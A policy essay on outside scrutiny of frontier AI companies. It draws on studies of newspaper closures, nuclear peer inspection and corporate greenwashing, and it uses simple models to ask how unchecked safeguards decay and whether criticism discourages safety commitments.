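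In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and the resulting penalties by 15.2%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that violations became more serious, even if only slightly more common.

A town's decline might cause both the closure of its newspaper and more corporate crime, so Heese and colleagues tested whether this could explain their result. They found that the effect was concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper and among more visible companies, which a paper would have been most likely to cover. The effect also appeared when they looked only at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, which took classified advertising income from newspapers but had no obvious connection to corporate crime.

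The study could count only violations that a government agency had detected. If losing a newspaper also made violations harder to detect, the real increase was larger than the study measured.

*When Spotlights Fade* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) found a bigger effect on individuals. It covered almost 950,000 financial advisers and 247 newspaper closures between 2011 and 2017. Advisers in counties that lost a paper became 19.28% more likely to commit misconduct, relative to the average rate. They also became less likely to lose their jobs over it, which helps explain why more of them risked it.

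The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds, already oversaw those advisers. It runs a free website where anyone can look up an adviser's record, but many clients never do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. According to CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Such a body could be well worth having, but the experience of financial advisers suggests that AI would still need outside critics.

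### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

The best-known success of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities set up to inspect one another's plants after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that operates a US nuclear plant has belonged to INPO ever since, according to a document from the federal regulator, the NRC.

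INPO's inspection teams include staff from other utilities, and James Ellis of INPO mentions tough language and numerical grades in slides he prepared for CISAC, a Stanford research centre. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, E&E News quotes the regulator's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying the process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". E&E News also reports that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO's creation. That record is limited evidence of INPO's effect, because all the utilities joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and government regulation continued throughout.

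INPO keeps its reports confidential, so its success might seem to show that an industry can do without public scrutiny. But INPO had a great deal of force behind it:

- **The regulator.** King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.
- **Insurance.** A utility's grade affects what it pays for insurance and how much cover it can get, according to slides from CSIS, a think tank in Washington. INPO can also take a complaint to a utility's board.
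- **Shared liability.** A law called the Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear operators share the cost of a serious accident. The blogger Devanney, who is scathing about the NRC, argues that utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them realize that they were insuring each other.
- **Little competition.** Regulation limited how much utilities competed, so a visiting engineer from another company was not a commercial threat.

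People who wanted to copy INPO have usually wanted to keep the regulator too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the co-chair of the presidential commission said that an INPO for oil drilling would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). INPO's membership is also under strain as new kinds of company arrive. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* notes that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining.

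### How much of this applies to AI

All these researchers had systematic records of what happened. Zou used satellite readings, and Heese and colleagues used the records of 44 federal agencies. The polluters and companies controlled neither source. King and Lenox relied on emissions reports that the plants wrote themselves, but the government required those reports from both members and non-members. A 1.1% rise in violations is visible only in data on thousands of them. There is no such data for catastrophes caused by AI.

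Harm from AI may also come late and be hard to trace. Someone who steals a model's weights has no reason to announce it and might not use them for years. An attacker who planned with a model's help may also have used other models and library books. If nobody can connect the harm to the company, the company won't face the reputational penalty that seems to have kept financial advisers honest.

So the studies' findings about behaviour probably apply to AI better than their findings about detection. An AI company has at least as much reason as a county to look its best on the day of a test. It also has the most to gain when it is close to a threshold, as Anthropic was to its AI research threshold in July 2026. Most of OpenAI's outside assessments last for weeks or months, and the company knows when they begin and end. Zou's result for sites with daily measurement is a good argument for keeping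 evaluators in place permanently.

AI has at most traces of the first two of the four elements that supported INPO. No regulator is ready to shut down an AI company on an evaluator's word. Insurers could charge careless companies more, but they would need to know which ones were careless. AI companies don't share liability for one another's disasters, and they compete fiercely. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn much that Anthropic wants to keep secret. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and argues that voluntary schemes can still play an important part in AI safety. They can, but the nuclear scheme was voluntary mostly in name, since Devanney thinks a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get.

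Some differences favour AI companies. Many of their employees took the job because they worry about catastrophe, which can't have been true of many people at wood-products factories. A catastrophe would also ruin the company that caused it, so leaders have a selfish reason to prevent one, just as leaders of chemical companies had a selfish reason to prevent explosions.

The effects in these studies are also mostly modest. They suggest that an unwatched company neglects a few precautions, especially under pressure, rather than abandoning safety altogether. A few percent more ordinary pollution does a few percent more harm, but the harm from an AI company's lapses depends on whether it neglected a critical safeguard.

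### How scrutiny of AI companies could weaken

Public trackers of AI companies could close, because much of this monitoring depends on very few people. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored the companies on their safety practices, was largely the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, and a project like that ends when its author no longer wants to continue.

The newspaper studies suggest that such a loss does the most harm when no other watcher remains. Heese and colleagues found the effect mainly in counties whose only paper closed. AI companies have several watchers, including the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project, METR and many journalists, but these mostly do different jobs, so the others might not make up for the loss of one. When Anthropic removed its White House commitments from its website, the Midas Project noticed, and nobody else is known to have done so. The public may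 already depend on one group for the tedious work of comparing old and new versions of AI companies' web pages.

**Companies could use the courts against their critics.** In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing it, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized its plan to restructure, including Encode and the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI was requesting his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI replied that Encode had backed Musk's side in the case and that it wanted to know who was funding its opponents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said the dispute had made it hard for his group to buy insurance.

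A few months of legal bills can be serious for a small charity, but both groups kept speaking out. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 the following February, and Calvin was still publishing long lists of complaints in October 2026, this time about Anthropic. The subpoenas also brought OpenAI a lot of bad publicity, some of it from its own staff. Nobody can count how many people read about the deputy at the door and decided to work on something else.

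**Critics could come to depend on Anthropic's money.** The people most willing to pay for work on AI risk include Anthropic's employees and early investors. One of those investors, Dustin Moskovitz, is a main funder of the foundation Coefficient Giving. Anthropic's share sale gave such employees and investors far more wealth to give away, and that wealth would shrink if the company's reputation collapsed.

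The Center for AI Safety is a good counterexample. It received millions of dollars from the same foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, in 2022 and 2023, and it still organized the MisAnthropic Statement. Newspapers are another. They sell advertising to the companies they write about, and earlier research that Heese and colleagues cite found that this slants their coverage. Misconduct still rose when newspapers closed, so even a compromised watcher seems better than none. Money would mainly deter people from proposing projects they didn't expect to get a grant for, and unproposed projects leave no record.

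**Evaluators could lose access.** METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. A company that didn't want to expel its evaluators could still restrict their access for a few weeks during a crisis and give a reasonable excuse.

Local governments run many of America's pollution monitors, which puts them in a similar position. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors shut down more often on days when the same governments had forecast bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took about a third fewer samples on those days, and clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas showed a similar pattern. They tested more than 1,300 monitors, so most local governments seem to have behaved well.

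So far Anthropic has mostly moved toward more scrutiny. It asked METR to review its August Risk Report when it didn't have to, and has since given METR more access. This reflects well on its current leaders, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if the news were very bad.

**People could decide that the best company doesn't need watching.** This has happened in other industries. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of companies that reported their own violations and promised to police themselves. Those companies' compliance also improved, so on average they seem to have deserved the trust. But the regulators could still inspect a plant if they changed their minds.

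Anthropic has the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and discloses more of its own failures than its competitors do, so a critic with limited time might sensibly focus on xAI instead. The public argument of the past few months suggests that few critics have done so. Anthropic attracts an unusual amount of criticism, partly because it claims to be different. Scrutiny is probably more likely to relax among people who know the company well, such as officials who rely on its advice and evaluators who like its staff.

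### A leader that nobody checks

In a hypothetical case, a company much like Anthropic leads the industry. On January 1, outside checking ends as the evaluators stop work, the trackers close, and journalists move on to another subject. The company's leaders remain as sincere as they were in December.

Suppose the company has 20 safeguards that outsiders can't see. Each has a 10% chance a year of failing silently, as the filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms did, and the company's staff catch and fix half of the failures. On average, one safeguard will be off without anyone knowing after one year, and about three will be after three years.

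A hypothetical second company has the same 20 safeguards and the same published policy, but is run by people who care only about winning. In the first week they switch off the five most expensive safeguards. The other 15 decay at the same rate as at the first company, so about six safeguards are off after one year and seven after three.

Staff at the sincere company can still see that their leaders mean well. After a year, though, objecting that the company would have to explain a change in public no longer helps them much. If the company doubles in size every year, after three years at most one employee in eight will remember working under outside scrutiny. At the second company, some engineers know about the five missing safeguards from the start. A few resign, and most of those who stay are the ones who minded least, so complaints may be rarer by the third year than in the first.

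**Rivals** have to decide whether to match the leader. Suppose a last clean check in December left them 75% confident that the leader complied, and they think a compliant company has a 10% chance each year of starting to cut corners. Their confidence falls to about 68% after one year and 55% after three. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to be careful, a rival needed to be more than 70% confident, so it would stop being careful within a year even though the sincere leader hadn't changed its intentions.

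Three years without a disaster would do little to reassure a rival that the leader is being careful. If carelessness raised the yearly chance of a visible disaster from 1% to 3%, three years without one would increase the rival's confidence only from 55% to 56%. Unlike the public, though, a rival can hire the leader's former employees, and some of them will say what they saw.

After one year, lawmakers have the leader's published reports, and after three they also have a clean record. They may conclude that voluntary policies work and turn to other problems, or they may write the leader's policy into law because a company can evidently follow it and stay in business. That reasoning is roughly right if the leader is sincere. If the leader is insincere, the law will require practices that nobody has shown to be affordable, and the first honest company that tries to comply will find them more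 expensive than the leader's accounts suggested.

The five premises of the race to the top then look like this:

| Premise | Sincere leader | Insincere leader | Seen from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adopts costly safeguards | True | True until January | The same |
| It keeps them | Mostly true, with about three failures by year three | False from the first week | The same, unless staff talk |
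| Others can tell | False | False | The same |
| They reward it or press its rivals | They reward its reputation | It gets the same reward at lower cost | The same at first; the insincere leader may grow faster |
| Rivals match the practice | They match the documents | They match the documents | The same |

Only the second premise depends on the leader's character. The third fails whether or not the leader is sincere, and the last two fail with it. Sincerity still matters a great deal to anyone those extra safeguards might protect, but it doesn't make the leader's example more persuasive to a rival.

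Outsiders who judged by the number of known lapses would even mistake the insincere company for the sincere one. By the end of the third year, the sincere company has caught and published about three of its own lapses, while the insincere one has admitted to none.

Restarting the checks would not by itself distinguish the two companies. Suppose evaluators return at the end of the third year and give a month's notice. The insincere company switches its five safeguards back on, much as the air near Zou's monitors got cleaner every sixth day. Evaluators who tested only the current systems would find about two faults at the insincere company and three at the sincere one. To tell the companies apart, they would need the logs from the years without checks.

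## Whether scrutiny can discourage safety commitments

Hidden lapses build up when nobody checks a company, but checking could also do harm by encouraging companies to promise less, since they can break only the promises they have made. Critics can compare nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and list what Anthropic removed, but Z.ai has published no framework for them to check. A manager at a rival company who read the coverage of RSP 3.0 in February 2026 might have concluded that Anthropic should never have promised to pause.

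### Why an honest company might promise less

Suppose a published commitment gains a company 2 units of goodwill. No matter how hard it tries, the company has a 10% chance of missing the commitment by accident, and it loses 30 units if outsiders discover the miss. If they discover half of all misses, the expected loss is 10% × 50% × 30 = 1.5 units, so the commitment is worth making. If better scrutiny raises the discovery rate to 80%, the expected loss rises to 2.4 units, and the company is better off not making the commitment. It may continue the same safety work in private, but rivals then have less to copy, and its own staff can no longer point to a public target when someone wants to cut corners.

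If companies skip safeguards on purpose, as they do in the inspection game, more checking can only help. Accidents change that result, and several of Anthropic's known lapses, including the missing filters on its contractor platforms, look accidental.

Anthropic's October filing warned investors that its views on safety could attract "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is weak evidence, since lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings. The warning also covers both opponents of Anthropic's safety views and people who want it to keep its promises.

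### Which companies go quiet

In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) model how companies respond when an activist threatens to expose them. They define greenwash as publicizing accurate good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad. One of their examples is Royal Caribbean, which advertised its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 cruise ships had it.

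In the model, a company has two activities, and each turns out well or badly. Its manager may learn the results before reporting to the public, and can leave results out but can't lie about them. Investors know how often the company's activities turn out well and how often its manager is informed, and they value the company accordingly. If the company reports one success and omits its other activity, an activist investigates and may find a hidden failure and punish the company for it. If the company reports nothing, the activist doesn't investigate.

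The choice is difficult only when the manager knows of one success and one failure. Suppose a success is worth 10 to the company and a failure is worth nothing. Without an activist, the company always does best by reporting only the success. With an expected penalty of 10 for hiding the failure, the model gives these values for three made-up companies:

| Company | Reports both | Reports only the success | Reports nothing |
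|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty: 40% of activities go well, manager knows half the results | **10** | 4 | 5 |
| Green: 80% go well, manager knows half the results | 10 | 8 | **12.7** |
| Green and well informed: 80% go well, manager knows 90% of the results | **10** | 8 | 5.7 |

Investors expect little of the dirty company, so it gains by announcing a success even if it also reports a failure. They already expect the green company to do well, so it gains little by announcing a success and loses a lot by admitting a failure. Investors aren't very suspicious when it stays silent, because its manager often doesn't know the results. But if they know that the manager is nearly always informed, they take silence as a sign of bad news, and the company does better to report everything.

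With a penalty this large, companies disclose nothing if the chance that their activities go well is above 1/(2 − *θ*), where *θ* is the chance that the manager knows a given result. This threshold is 67% when *θ* is 50%, and 91% when *θ* is 90%. Lyon and Maxwell call the companies above the threshold "uninformed greens" and those below it "informed browns". They conclude that companies with poor prospects are better targets for activists who want more disclosure.

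Anthropic looks rather like an uninformed green firm, because it has a better reputation for safety than its rivals and has repeatedly been surprised by what it found in its own systems. The model therefore gives some support to the view that attacks on Anthropic will backfire.

It also suggests a remedy, which is for the company to learn more about itself and let outsiders see that it has done so. Lyon and Maxwell's example is environmental management systems, which measure a company's impacts reliably. In the model, when the manager is almost certain to know the results, companies with mixed records disclose everything. But a company has no reason to install such a system, because it could no longer claim ignorance, so governments may have to push companies to adopt one. At an AI company, better monitoring of internal models would serve a similar purpose. Embedded evaluators could also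 help by telling the public how much the company knows.

However, the model leaves out the main benefit of scrutiny, which is that it can make companies act more safely. The model's activist punishes hypocrisy rather than harm, and the company's record is fixed, so scrutiny can't improve it. In Gujarat, by contrast, factories cut their pollution when auditors started reporting truthfully.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

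Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the RSP, makes a related argument from his experience at Anthropic. He wants to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain", partly because he thinks burdensome rules that achieve little provoke a backlash against safety work in general. A rigid commitment is useful if the people who wrote it predicted the future correctly. If they didn't, the people carrying it out may think it unreasonable and work to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose.

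Karnofsky's main example is the old policy's higher thresholds. People generally understood the policy to require security against state-backed thieves once models reached those thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance this would happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in time without pausing, possibly for years. The prospect of a pause gave the company a strong reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he says he felt the pressure.

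Karnofsky also thinks commitments can direct effort to the wrong place. To meet its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy a model's weights. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it took attention from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. He thinks the commitment to make models resist jailbreaks worked better because it was ambitious but achievable.

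He wants people to judge a revision by whether it improves the policy, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He says that if he had considered later changes dishonourable, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023. This is the clearest first-hand evidence that fear of criticism can discourage commitments, though it comes from the person whose revision the critics were attacking.

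RSP 3.0 is already more cautious in this way. It requires outside review of Risk Reports only at a very high level of capability. Karnofsky says this is partly because there was too little time to refine the threshold, and partly because Anthropic had little experience with such reviews and didn't want to commit to them before it had found suitable reviewers. Anthropic planned to seek reviews before they were required anyway, and did. Exceeding a commitment is better than falling short of it, but a rival that read only the policy would have seen a weaker standard than the one Anthropic was following, and nothing obliged Anthropic to keep following the stronger one.

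### What easy revision would cost

Mowshowitz replied to Karnofsky that public anger was how the old commitments were enforced. Karnofsky's own theory depends on something similar. He thinks RSPs work because companies find it embarrassing to fall short of a public standard. If loosening a standard carries no stigma, a company about to fall short can avoid the embarrassment by lowering the standard first. Karnofsky accepts that revising the policy should involve some friction, but he wants less than there was for version 3.0, which he began pushing for a year before it appeared.

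Outsiders also often lack the facts needed to judge a revision on its merits. For example, only Anthropic knew whether its security already met the standard it narrowed in May 2025. A presumption against loosening puts the burden of explanation on the company, which has the facts. This presumption can reasonably be weak when a rule is years from applying and grow stronger as the date approaches.

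Karnofsky still has a good point about critics who treat every revision as a betrayal. If a company expects the same reaction to a sensible change as to a cynical one, criticism gives it no reason to choose the sensible change.

A company that promises nothing can't be called a hypocrite, but it can still be criticized as negligent. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F, and METR names the companies that signed the Seoul commitments and then published nothing. Lyon and Maxwell cite an older result by the economists Milgrom and Roberts, in which an audience that assumes the worst about missing information can force a company to disclose everything. The result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the audience knows the company has the information.

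SB 53 also limits the problem by requiring large developers to have a safety framework even if it attracts criticism, but it lets them decide how much the framework promises. Scrutiny is therefore more likely to discourage ambitious promises than basic ones. That is still bad for a race to the top, because those are the promises Anthropic wants rivals to match.

### Two purposes of scrutiny

Some people accept that scrutiny is useful but think critics should direct less of it at Anthropic. There is a decent argument for this view, because critics would probably find more and worse problems in an hour spent examining a more careless company, such as xAI. Amodei, who has welcomed harsh criticism, does not share the view.

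How much danger a company poses also depends on what its models can do and whether it responds to criticism. A careless company with weak models may be less dangerous than a fairly careful one with frontier models. Z.ai is a better candidate for attention than most because its safety grade is very poor and its models are strong at hacking. But criticism may not change its behaviour much if Chinese companies respond mainly to regulation.

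Reducing danger is only one purpose of scrutiny, however. Another is to keep the leader's example credible, so that rivals and lawmakers can rely on it. The two purposes call for different work:

| | Reducing the danger a company poses | Keeping the leader's example credible |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom to check** | Companies with capable models and weak safeguards that might respond to pressure | Whichever company others are copying |
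| **What to look for** | Missing safeguards, whether or not the company promised them | Differences between what the company says and what it does |
| **Value of finding nothing** | Low | High |

An investigation that finds nothing can still help a critic who is trying to reduce danger. In the earlier example of two competing companies, a check that found nothing persuaded the rival to be careful. This is a reason to keep checking a leader that has passed every check so far.

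Scrutinizing Anthropic and scrutinizing careless companies compete for resources less than they seem to, because different people do the work. METR can inspect Anthropic because Anthropic lets it in, and leaving would not give it access to DeepSeek. Groups that work from public documents can choose which companies to study, so the case for spending more time on careless ones is stronger for them. If rivals stopped copying Anthropic, the special reason for watching it would disappear, but its models would still be dangerous enough to need checking.

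### What companies have done under scrutiny

Companies that publish little sometimes seem to escape criticism. Lyon and Maxwell contrast BP, which often publicized its efforts to reduce global warming, with Exxon, one of the loudest climate change sceptics. Activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave BP a mock award for best greenwash and paid less attention to Exxon. Lyon and Maxwell also cite interviews in which many managers said they worried that promoting their good works would look self-serving.

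The MisAnthropic Statement singled out Anthropic, the AI company with the best safety grade. Chakravorti criticized Anthropic's prospectus for what it left out, although it contained 69,800 words on risks. But Anthropic may have drawn this criticism because it was one of the most prominent companies in the world and was about to sell shares. OpenAI, which has a lower grade, also attracts plenty of criticism. Nobody appears to have compared how much criticism AI companies receive with how much they disclose, after allowing for their size and the power of their models.

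There is better evidence on how criticism affects disclosure. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues, according to research that Lyon and Maxwell cite. Exxon had to describe the spill to its shareholders, but its competitors also wrote more. Companies in environmentally sensitive industries were also more likely to disclose their carbon emissions after shareholders filed resolutions against them.

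A company can disclose more without becoming more candid. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied which companies disclosed mainly their least harmful impacts. An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, covers 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. It scores selective disclosure by taking the share of relevant environmental measures that a company disclosed and subtracting the share of its total environmental damage that those measures covered. In its example, a railway discloses 22 of 27 pollutants, or 81%, but these account for only 51% of its damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that reveals its worst impacts and leaves out the trivial ones gets a negative score.

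Companies that did more damage were less selective in what they reported. An increase in damage of one standard deviation went with a fall in selectivity of nearly half a standard deviation. Marquis and colleagues think this is because regulators and activists watch such companies more closely, which makes misleading reports riskier. The number of environmental groups in a country made no difference to companies overall, but the most damaging companies were especially candid where there were many such groups, and also where civil liberties were strong. This suggests that public criticism is less likely to work on Chinese AI companies, whose critics at home have much less freedom to speak.

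The study's evidence on this question is limited in two important ways. It measured scrutiny only indirectly, through factors such as the damage a company caused and the number of activist groups nearby. It also gave a company that disclosed nothing a score of zero, the same as one that disclosed everything. If the railway had reacted to criticism by withdrawing its report, its score would have improved from 0.30 to 0. The results barely changed when the researchers excluded companies that disclosed nothing, so those zeros did not produce the finding. But excluding these companies can't show whether scrutiny had led some of them to disclose nothing.

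Anthropic discloses much more than it did in 2023, but over the same period it has made fewer promises that could force it to stop. A company that wanted to avoid being caught breaking promises would behave in much the same way, because reporting what it has done is less risky than committing to what it will do. However, Anthropic had other reasons for both changes, and its staff were discussing something like version 3.0 long before the public argument about it.

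Anthropic also seems to describe its safety work differently to investors. Mowshowitz thinks its prospectus downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that Anthropic expects most of its plan for slowing down to apply only if the whole industry takes part. University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, a summary of later research on companies that exaggerate or understate their environmental record, quotes Lyon saying that companies "communicate based on who's watching them most closely". If investors now watch Anthropic more closely than safety researchers do, it may start to promise less in public for reasons unrelated to its critics.

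### Criticism that doesn't punish openness

Critics can avoid much of the harm by changing how they score companies. Suppose ten safety practices matter, and one company has published commitments on all ten, kept eight and reported the two lapses itself. Another has published only three commitments and kept them all.

| Scoring rule | Open company | Quiet company |
|---|---|---|
| Number of known lapses | 2 | 0 |
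| Share of published commitments kept | 80% | 100% |
| Share of the ten practices it has shown it follows | 80% | 30% |
| The same, with half credit for lapses it reported and fixed | 90% | 30% |

A company that discloses little looks better than a more open one unless scorers count non-disclosure as failure. Researchers who score AI companies on their public disclosures already do roughly this, but their approach also penalizes companies that have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Scorers could count such measures as disclosed if an independent evaluator sees them in confidence and vouches for them. They should also give more weight to the practices that matter most, as Marquis and Toffel did with pollutants, or companies will publish a lot about the easy ones.

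When one company discloses a failure, critics can ask its competitors about the same problem. After Anthropic's report on its contractor platforms, the obvious question for OpenAI and Google was whether their own filters covered every platform that contractors use. The House Democrats who wrote to five AI companies in October 2026 took this approach. A company then gains less by keeping quiet, because it has to answer, refuse or lie. Critics also help by saying what correction would be adequate, which gives the company a reason to make it.

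Treating self-reported lapses more leniently can make commitments worthwhile again. In the example at the start, the company lost 30 if outsiders discovered a lapse, and an 80% chance of discovery meant the commitment wasn't worth making. Suppose critics, customers and regulators penalize the company by only 10 for a lapse that it notices and reports promptly. If it hid the lapse, it would lose 80% × 30 = 24 on average, so it reports it. The average loss from making the commitment falls from 2.4 to 1, which is less than the 2 the company earns in goodwill.

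But if outsiders would discover only 20% of hidden lapses, the expected penalty for hiding one is 6, and the company keeps quiet. With these penalties, leniency gets the company to confess only if outsiders would discover more than a third of the lapses it hides.
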